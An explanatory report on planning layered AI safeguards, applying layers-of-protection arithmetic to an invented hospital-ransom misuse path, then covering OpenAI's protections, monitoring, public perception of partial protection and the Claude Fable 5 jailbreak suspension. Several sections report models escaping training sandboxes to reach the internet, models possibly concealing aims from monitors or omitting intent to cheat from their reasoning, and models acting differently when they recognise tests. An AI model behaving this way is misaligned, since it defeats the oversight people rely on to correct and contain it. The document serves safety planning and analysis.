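A path to harm is a sequence of events that starts with something ordinary, such as a person opening an account, and ends in damage. For example, a company might sell an AI agent that does technical work on computer networks, and someone might use it to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records for ransom.

Planners tend to list the paths they already worry about. A classification that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues devised for much larger dangers helps them find others. It calls a risk malicious if the people who cause it intend the harm, an accident risk if they foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, and an unseen risk if they didn't know it was possible. The ransom attack is malicious. The same agent could also delete the records by mistake during honest maintenance, which is a separate path that refusing criminal requests wouldn't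 block. Nobody can list the unseen risks, so a plan also needs some safeguards that work even when the path is unknown, such as releasing the agent to a few users first.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that complex systems often fail even when every component meets its requirements, because the components interact in ways nobody expected. Planners often miss these failures by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The hospital's map should include the contractor who gives the agent its passwords and the staff who approve its changes.

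The next table assigns safeguards to the ransom path and notes what each one depends on.

| Job | Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The model refuses to help | The company's written policy on cyber misuse |
| Prevent | A classifier blocks the request | The same written policy |
| Detect | Staff review suspicious accounts and close them | Flags from the classifier |
| Limit | The hospital keeps its records on a separate network | The hospital's technicians |
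| Repair | The hospital restores the records from offline backups | Backups that someone has tested |

Some of the five safeguards could fail together. A gap in the policy could weaken both preventive ones, and the staff who review accounts never see what the classifier misses.

### Layers of protection analysis

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Chemical companies do assign a number to each layer, using a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA).

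The analyst takes one path at a time and begins with how often its initiating event happens, such as a pump failing. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* defines as the chance that a barrier fails given that it is required:

frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

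A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is what AI researchers would call a miss rate. If the current accident frequency is above the company's target, the plant needs another layer, whose PFD must be no higher than the target frequency divided by the current one. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) also expresses the PFD as a risk reduction factor, 1 ÷ PFD, so a layer that fails once in 100 demands reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

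Most of the skill is in deciding which layers to count when multiplying failure probabilities. To count, a layer must be able to stop the harm by itself, work regardless of what set off the accident and whether the other counted layers have failed, and be auditable.

Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in ten years. Two safeguards remain. An alarm prompts an operator to act, which fails 1 time in 10 when needed, and an automatic shut-off closes the inlet, which fails 1 time in 100. The tank should therefore overflow about once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge as the failed level control, the alarm can't be counted as a safeguard, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. Something similar happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005. A gauge stuck, the alarms that relied on it did not sound, and a separate high-level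 switch also failed. The tank overflowed and the fuel vapour exploded.

Analysts usually take their PFDs from tables of round numbers, so a LOPA result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) shows how much one round number can hide. It first uses LOPA, with a PFD of 0.01 for a plant's control system, and gets an accident probability of one in ten million. It then repeats the analysis with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each cause of failure its own probability, and puts the chance of a sensor failure alone between 10.5% and 21.5%.

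### A misuse path worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 40 people try to use the agent for a ransom attack on a hospital, and all would succeed without safeguards. In separate tests, the model's refusals miss 10% of attempts, the classifier misses 5% and the account reviews miss 20%. The separate network fails to contain half of intrusions, and the backups fail 20% of the time. The company's target is at most one successful attack in 100 years, or 0.01 a year.

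| Which safeguards earn credit | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.004 (one in 250 years) |
| All but the refusals, which share a policy with the classifier | 0.04 (one in 25 years) |
| Only the classifier and the hospital's two safeguards, since account reviews depend on the classifier | 0.2 (one in 5 years) |
| Only the classifier, since the company can't audit hospitals | 2 |

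The company easily meets its target if it multiplies all the factors together, but misses it by a factor of 200 under the strictest rules. Suppose hospitals agree to audits, so the estimate is 0.2 a year. The company needs another twentyfold reduction to meet its target. It could add a monitor that watches the agent's actions directly instead of waiting for the classifier's flags, and require identity checks for network work. If each fails 20% of the time and their failures are independent, the estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 a year, just inside the target.

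The company also has to decide whether to give the AI itself any credit for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum, with what they call the dependability perspective at one end. There, engineers give the AI no credit for good behaviour and surround it with simpler systems they understand better. At the other end, engineers claim full credit for careful training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end but acknowledge that the surrounding systems often need AI too, because a simple program can't perceive a road or follow a conversation well enough to judge what is dangerous.

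### Where the method fits badly

Unlike a pump stopped by a valve, an attacker may try again. If each of the 40 people makes ten independent attempts, the chance that the classifier misses at least one of a person's attempts rises from 5% to 40%. If the hospital's two safeguards are the only other layers, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 1.6 a year.

LOPA can also undervalue a safeguard. It gave the account reviews no credit because they depend on the classifier's flags. But if reviewers close an account after three blocked requests, each person gets only three tries, and the expected number of successes falls from 1.6 to about 0.6 a year, at least until people open new accounts. That makes the reviews one of the most useful safeguards in the plan against persistent attackers.

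Attackers can also change paths. When a company blocks the direct request, some blocked attackers may steal a verified customer's account instead, which raises the initiating frequency of a path that seemed rarely used. A planner who analyses paths one by one should therefore add up the results and then ask where blocked attackers would go. *Cyber LOPA* extends the method to control systems that fail through security breaches as well as physical faults. This helps account for attackers who disable a layer, but someone still has to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

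Those estimates are the hardest part. *Cyber LOPA* notes that analysts take the frequency of an initiating event from field data, and *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* could draw on a database of equipment failures and on experts. AI developers have no comparable record for classifiers. A company may also retrain its classifier every few weeks, after which the old failure rate is for an earlier version.

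The method is still worth using, mainly because it makes a team justify the credit it gives each safeguard. A team that has to write down why its monitor is independent may discover that the monitor isn't. The final number is much less reliable, and a developer who reports "0.008 attacks a year" to the board without saying so is misusing the method.

### OpenAI's four layers

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it plans its protections. It describes four layers: alignment, which should make the model unlikely to attempt harm; sandboxing; safeguards that block harmful requests or actions; and monitoring. The account explains which layers the company relies on at each stage of a model's life, but it gives no probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs).

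| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | More of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system-level controls, increasingly |

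The shift follows from how the model is used. During training, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well aligned a model is, but it can isolate the model, which needs little access to the outside world at that stage. An employee who wants the model's help with a real project has to give it more of that access, but by then the company should have better evidence about its behaviour.

Under this arrangement, OpenAI depends most on alignment, the hardest layer to test, when the model has the most access. Monitoring may not compensate, because a model could defeat both layers by concealing its aims.

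OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident as its reason for not relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A second escape, on 20 September, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI disclosed that a model in training got around the network isolation through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. A sandbox that held last year's model may also fail to hold one that is better at finding software flaws. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

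OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, a written argument that the training is safe. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the argument harder to make than it is for an aircraft.

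Since its own sandbox incidents, Anthropic too has wanted live monitoring as well as isolation. For the public release of Claude Fable 5, it relied heavily on classifiers with a wide safety margin. In its November account, OpenAI gives more weight to alignment at that stage. The two companies may differ less in practice than this contrast suggests, since both train their models to refuse and use classifiers.

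The Frontier Model Forum reports that a model with stronger alignment might need fewer restrictions on access. That is reasonable if the evidence for alignment is good. If the evidence is weak, a developer would be removing a safeguard it can test and relying instead on alignment, which it can't test. Some of the Forum's members also forecast risks to schedule safeguards, since some safeguards take far longer to build than others.

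### Finding out that a safeguard has failed

A safeguard that has stopped working can look exactly like one that nobody has challenged, so someone has to check it. If a safeguard silently breaks λ times a year on average, and the developer checks it every T years and repairs it at once, then for small values

share of time it is broken and nobody knows ≈ λT ÷ 2

If a monitor breaks about once in two years, it is broken without anyone knowing 2% of the time with monthly checks, 0.5% with weekly checks, and about 21% with yearly checks. With yearly checks, a monitor that misses 1% of attacks when it works would miss about 22% overall, and improving its accuracy would hardly help.

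Checking that a monitor is switched on is easier than checking that it would notice something serious. OpenAI tried to check whether its new monitors would do so by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The September escape was a fairer test because nobody had designed the monitors with it in mind. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

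Investigators also need records that an agent can't alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which would also prevent staff from changing them by accident.

People who know about a failure sometimes have a reason to keep quiet. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blaming people for creating risks encourages prevention but often also concealment. They add that organisations must make sure warnings of new risks reach decision-makers. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident, which shows how easily this can fail.

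Outsiders can help if employees can talk to them. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics found the arrangement much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For now, the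 arrangement seems better suited to checking claims OpenAI has already made than to finding failures nobody has noticed.

### Who stops the system, and when

Detection prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

OpenAI has published figures for all three terms on the left. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and stopping takes up to 35 seconds. The total is about an hour, which would have been enough in July but is too slow for an agent that can do damage in minutes. For fast harms, the decision to stop has to be automatic, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend an alert that pauses a training run without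 waiting for a person.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, the system that stops a model in 35 seconds. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. Once someone stops the job, Control Room refuses permission. The delay arises because the software stores permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down or is attacked, it blocks all requests for the models it covers until it recovers. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this a safe failure, like a faulty train coming to a halt.

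Halting everything works for research. A hospital that depends on an agent could suffer from a sudden shutdown, so a plan for a public product needs smaller steps as well. For the invented network agent, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Action | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action monitor stops reporting | The agent loses access to networks | Automatic | At once |
| A tester confirms a universal jailbreak for cyber requests | The company suspends the riskiest network functions | On-call safety lead | 4 hours |
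| Tests show the action monitor missing more than 25% of attacks | The company repairs it or restricts the agent | Head of safety | 2 weeks |
| A hospital attack succeeds with the agent's help | The company withdraws all network functions pending an outside review | On-call safety lead | 1 hour |

The 25% comes from the LOPA estimate, because at that miss rate the expected number of attacks reaches the target of 0.01 a year. The deadlines are guesses, and a real company should rehearse them.

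Who should act depends on how much time there is. OpenAI usually passes decisions through an advisory group, senior management and a board committee, which suits decisions that take weeks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the advisory group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening protections, and commits the company to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges. In an emergency, the on-call lead needs the authority to stop the system first and explain afterwards, and nobody whose bonus depends on the product should be able to overrule that decision alone.

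A plan should also specify the conditions for bringing the system back. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and when training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet connection. Anyone with access can check that condition. In August, by contrast, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Unless someone decides beforehand how much evidence is enough, the company can raise or lower that standard as its patience changes.

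Pauses and monitoring burden companies, which is the main reason to doubt that they will keep to their triggers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the covered models, and that the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI says that pausing also put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

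### Prevention, response and resilience

Triggers and shutdowns limit harm that has already begun, which is too late for some harms. The three defences in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model of human extinction are prevention, response and resilience. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover, for example because they live in isolated places or have years of stored food.

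How much a response can limit harm depends on how the harm grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish dangers whose effects are already large when people can first react from those that grow afterwards, either in a few big jumps or in many moderate steps. An engineered virus that spreads from person to person grows in many moderate steps, and people have a chance to intervene at each one. If the first visible sign is the disaster itself, only prevention and resilience can protect people. Responses also have to be prepared in advance, because nobody can design a shutdown system during the emergency that requires it.

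These layers correspond loosely to the jobs in the planning procedure. Detection and limitation fall under response, and repair is part of resilience. But resilience in the 2020 paper means that a few survivors might rebuild after most people have died, which a planner can't count as repair in the ordinary sense.

Suppose prevention misses 5% of attempts, limitation fails for 20% of those, and repair undoes 90% of the remaining damage. If the harm is stolen money, 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the original harm remains. If the harm is death, repair undoes nothing and 1% remains. To reduce that to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut prevention's miss rate from 5% to 0.5%. The theft of a model's weights is also irreversible in practice, because nobody can recall the copies.

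Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion from an engineering perspective. They consider resilience a good strategy for new technologies when some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them, but not directly applicable where the risks are existential or irreversible. Its techniques can still help there if developers use them earlier, to detect near misses and impose controls before a system reaches a dangerous stage. On this view, the September escape should count as evidence about how a worse one might happen, and its quick discovery should provide little reassurance.

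### Safeguards that lose their effect

Even a careful plan describes the system only as it was when tested. After that, attackers learn, and developers replace the model with a more capable one every few months.

Monitoring is one safeguard that may fail. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if, for instance, it writes that it intends to cheat instead of leaving this out. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, and in December it described a general finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

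In the hospital example, if a new model raised the action monitor's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.008 to 0.016 a year. This would put the company over its target even though no part of the plan had broken and nobody had made a mistake. The company would find out only if it measured the monitor again with the new model.

Developers can slow this kind of decline. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training. If the graders had access to it, training could reward reasoning for looking good, and the model might learn to leave out what the monitor needs to read.

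Tests also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models get better at spotting inconsistencies and artificial data, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obvious to the next. Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's results. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

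A sensible precaution is to set an expiry date for the risk reduction credited to each safeguard, no later than the arrival of the next model. After that, the safeguard should get no credit, or at least much less, until someone tests it again. Retesting makes upgrades slower and more expensive, so a company under pressure will be tempted to reuse the old estimates.

OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards under which a developer would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the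 scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

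## How do people judge protection that is only partial?

Plans that accept some failures need the approval of people who don't do the calculations, such as board members, customers and voters. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge imperfect protection, mostly by asking them about insurance and vaccines. People judge the same amount of protection very differently depending on how it is described.

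### Insurance that might not pay

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea of probabilistic insurance, a policy that has some chance of not paying a valid claim. Their version refunded the premium if it didn't pay. Consumers disliked it, although the standard theory of rational choice implies that a risk-averse person should prefer it, at a suitably reduced price, to a policy that always pays.

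Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, tested a more realistic version without the refund. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a 1-in-200 chance of catching fire each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover. The students then considered an identical policy, except that after a fire the insurer would draw a two-digit number at random and pay nothing if it matched the last two digits of the owner's social security number. With this 1% chance that the insurer wouldn't pay, the median student would pay only up to $500 a year.

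Expected fire damage is $625 a year, and the policy leaves 1% of that uncovered, so the flaw costs the owner an average of $6.25 a year. The students wanted a discount of 32 times that amount. They would pay more than the expected payout for perfect cover, but less than the expected payout for cover that works 99% of the time.

| Respondents | Insurance | Price of full cover | Price with a 1% chance of non-payment | Reduction |
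|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | Fire, $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 29% |
| The same students | Fire, $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 31% |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 | 30% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 25% |

In the last two surveys, the researchers set the price of full cover and asked how much less people would pay for the flawed policy. Even professional money managers wanted a discount of a quarter.

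Ordinary risk aversion can't explain discounts this large. If y is the most a person would pay for full cover and r is the chance that the policy doesn't pay, the standard theory predicts

price of the flawed policy ≈ (1 − r) × y

The owner would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-200 chance of an uninsured fire. The flawed policy leaves a 1-in-20,000 chance, which is a hundredth as large, so it should reduce the price by about a hundredth, or $7. Wakker and colleagues repeated the calculation for 20 mathematical descriptions of risk aversion, some of them extreme, and the predicted discount never exceeded 1.4%.

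They attribute the larger discounts to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, in which people can give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. The students priced the fire policy as if it had a 29% chance of not paying a claim.

The surveys used imaginary money, and some respondents may just have found the policy strange. But the random draw removes one sensible reason for wanting a large discount, the suspicion that an insurer who sometimes refuses to pay is dishonest.

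Wakker and colleagues also point out that nearly all real insurance is probabilistic, since policies exclude events such as wars and insurers can go bankrupt. People buy it anyway, presumably because nobody tells them how likely it is not to pay out. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a 1% miss rate might look worse than a competitor with a higher, unpublished rate.

People sometimes ignore small chances rather than giving them too much weight. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that few Americans in flood-prone areas bought flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidised it. In laboratory experiments, people tended to leave rare but large losses uninsured. Perhaps people find a rare danger easy to ignore until it appears as a defect in something they are about to buy.

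### Complete protection against part of a danger

Slovic and colleagues also tested whether people prefer protection that looks complete. They gave each college student one of two descriptions of a vaccine. In the first, a disease would strike 20% of the population, and the vaccine protected half of the people who received it. In the second, two equally likely strains would each strike 10%, and the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other.

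Both vaccines reduce a person's risk from 20% to 10%. Yet 57% of the students who read about the two strains said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read the first description. Tversky and Kahneman call this effect "pseudocertainty", because the protection is certain only for the part of the risk that the description singles out. They also expected an insurance policy that covers fire but not flood to be more attractive when described as "full protection against fire" than as a reduction in the overall chance of losing property.

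The 1985 account doesn't say how many students took part, but later experiments found the same effect. *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*, a conference poster by Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2019), describes three studies with 947 participants in total. Most of the vaccines in these studies prevented 70% of infections overall, some by being 100% effective against 70% of virus strains and others by being 70% effective against all strains.

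Stating the overall protection as a number reduced the effect only among participants who were better with numbers, while showing it in pictures reduced the effect for everyone. So a correct percentage may be least helpful to the people who are most likely to misjudge partial protection.

People may even accept less protection overall to eliminate one risk completely. In 1993, Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank plans for cleaning up two hazardous waste sites that caused eight and four cancer cases a year. Two of the plans prevented six cases each. A third prevented only five but eliminated all the cases at the smaller site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the better plans. Cleaning up a site completely can be worthwhile because the site no longer needs monitoring, but here it would result in one more cancer case a year than the other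 plans.

With AI, this preference could do more damage because attackers can choose their route. Suppose attackers can misuse a model through two equally useful routes, and each attacker tries once. A safeguard that blocks half the attempts on each route stops half the attackers. One that blocks every attempt on the first route and none on the second stops nobody who knows the second is open, even though blocking 100% of attacks on one route sounds better.

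People also tend to overlook dangers that a description leaves out. Slovic and colleagues showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how complete it was. People rated a version missing half of the causes about as complete as the full one, and experienced mechanics did little better. A developer's list of the dangers it has dealt with might similarly reassure readers, even if the list omits many others.

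### Relative and absolute risk

The vaccine in the 1985 study halves a person's risk, so its efficacy, also called the relative reduction, is 50%. It lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which is the absolute reduction. Dividing 1 by the absolute reduction gives the number of people who must receive the protection to prevent one case.

| | Risk without | Risk with | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | People protected per case prevented |
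|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine in the study | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 points | 10 |
| The same vaccine, rare disease | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01 points | 10,000 |
| A weaker vaccine, common disease | 20% | 15% | 25% | 5 points | 20 |

The third vaccine prevents 500 times as many cases per person vaccinated as the second, but an advertisement that gave only relative reductions would make the second look twice as good as the third.

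In a 2011 review of 35 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration, Elie Akl and colleagues found that people understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well. But people thought the benefit was larger, and found it more persuasive, when they read the relative figure.

AI developers have a similar choice. OpenAI's refusal rates for cyber jailbreak requests were 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. One could say that Astra refused 55% more of these requests than Sol, or that it let through 79% fewer. Both statements are correct, but neither gives the absolute reduction in cyberattacks.

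People's view of partial protection also depends on the period a risk figure covers. Slovic and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a single car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million, which makes wearing a seat belt seem hardly worthwhile. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying is about 1%, and that of at least one disabling injury is about 33%. In their experiments, people who considered the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts. For the same reason, giving an AI safeguard's miss rate per request could make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

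### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Developers rarely know a safeguard's miss rate exactly, and they may fear that admitting this will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. Four were online experiments with 4,249 participants, and one ran on the BBC News website with 1,531.

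In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, global temperature or the number of tigers in India. One group saw a single figure. Another also saw a numerical range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives each group's average trust on a seven-point scale.

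| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The vague statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.21, while the range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. People reacted in much the same way when the subject was immigration, whatever they already thought about it. On the BBC site, adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see the figure as less certain but did not measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

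Some of the lost trust in the number was reasonable, since a reader who learns that a figure may be wrong, but not by how much, has good reason to rely on it less. The word "estimated" by itself didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found no loss of trust from ranges, even for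 forecasts of deaths.

Ranges may do little harm to trust partly because people don't take much notice of them. In the UK study, adding a range did not make people think the number was less certain. In one of the 2020 experiments, doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Readers might therefore react to a miss rate "between 0.1% and 10%" much as they would to one "between 0.9% and 1.1%".

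Some studies are less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes a survey on environmental health risks in which about a third of people felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths. In their own studies, no way of stating uncertainty increased trust, so a developer who publishes a range should do so because it is accurate and not expect to be trusted more for it.

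### Partial protection against HIV

Most of these experiments measured opinions, but HIV prevention gives some evidence of what people do when they learn that a real protection is partial. In three randomised trials, male circumcision reduced men's risk of catching HIV through heterosexual sex. *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* puts the reduction at 51–60% when men are compared by the group they were assigned to. Health officials worried that circumcised men would think they were immune and take more risks. At 60% efficacy, men would have to take two and a half times as much risk as before to cancel the benefit.

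Most people seem to have understood that the protection was partial. In *Voluntary medical male circumcision and sexual practices among sexually active circumcised men*, a survey of 322 men in Mzuzu, Malawi, 85% said they understood this, but 13% believed circumcision protected them completely.

People were less clear about whom male circumcision protects from HIV than about whether the protection is partial. *Perceived HIV-protective benefits of male circumcision* surveyed 68 women in Malawi, and 96% knew that the protection was only partial. But 66% thought that it extended to women, though researchers have found no significant reduction in women's own risk. Some may have reasonably meant that a woman is safer if her partner is less likely to have HIV. Even so, J-PAL's *Circumcision, Information, and HIV Prevention in Malawi* reports that a 2008 information campaign made men more likely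 to believe that circumcision reduces women's risk, although the campaign hadn't mentioned women.

That campaign was an experiment with about 1,200 men in rural Malawi, in which researchers told a randomly selected group that circumcision reduces HIV transmission. *Responding to Risk* (Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton, 2014) found no evidence that this information led circumcised men to have riskier sex. The researchers measured risk-taking by condom purchases and the men's own reports, both immediately and a year later, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Response to Information?* (2011). According to J-PAL's *responding to risk* (2015), uncircumcised men who received the information took fewer risks but were no more likely to get circumcised.

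Larger surveys suggest the same. *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk compensation* (Shi, Li and Dushoff, 2017) compared circumcised and uncircumcised men in ten African countries before and after the World Health Organization began promoting the operation. But some men did report taking more risks. In *When I Was Circumcised I Was Taught Certain Things* (Riess, Achieng' and colleagues, 2010), most of the 30 circumcised men interviewed in Kenya reported no change or greater caution, but a minority said they took more risks. An observational study in Cape Town also found signs of greater risk-taking among men who had heard about the protection. Much of this evidence relies on what people were willing to say about their sex lives, so the Malawian data on condom purchases are especially useful.

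### Claims about AI safeguards

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that directly tested how people interpret a partial success rate for an AI safeguard. Two studies come fairly close. The first, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), asks people how far testing an AI system can eliminate flaws, keep out hackers or prevent harmful use. This measures general faith in testing, not whether people understand a claim such as "blocks 95% of attacks".

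The other study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked people to imagine working for a company and coming to believe that its largest AI model was capable of experience. Some read that the company had no safeguards against the model's suffering, and others read that it did. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the public's average answer was −0.70 without safeguards and 0.25 with them. These safeguards protect the AI instead of people, but the result is still suggestive, because learning that safeguards existed made a large difference even without a stated success rate.

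The appeal of complete protection probably applies to AI too, since it appeared with more than one kind of vaccine and a developer can easily describe a safeguard in terms of the one route it closes. The findings on ranges are less certain to apply. Readers of the BBC article already trusted the statisticians, who had nothing to sell, and might react differently to a range from a company describing its own product.

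The aversion to small failure rates may also carry over to AI safeguards, but there it would be harder to call a mistake, because an attacker who is stopped can try again. If a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of missing each attempt, someone who tries 34 times has a 29% chance of getting through at least once, the same figure the Stanford students' discount implied. Their reaction was far out of proportion for fire insurance, but it would be about right for a safeguard that faced that attacker.

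The HIV evidence is reassuring about people who bear the risk themselves. A man who overestimates his protection may contract HIV, so he has a strong reason to stay careful. But many of the people a failed AI safeguard would harm have no say in how much risk its developer takes.

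## What should the public and decision-makers be told?

The people a failed AI safeguard would harm depend on officials to protect them, and officials depend heavily on information from companies. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was and had no agreed way to describe it. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks while they resolved the disagreement.

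### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small group of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic said at launch that the model's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic's evidence included a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. According to the news site VKTR, the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though Anthropic acknowledged that completely preventing such jailbreaks is likely impossible.

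Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is a good result, but by the 3 ÷ n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours. At that rate, people who spent 10,000 hours attacking the public model would find about 30. The result also doesn't cover narrower jailbreaks, one of which caused the trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
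| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials that its researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with an additional classifier |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the first days, largely from unnamed sources. At least five other companies also called senior officials. One official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter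 imposing the controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

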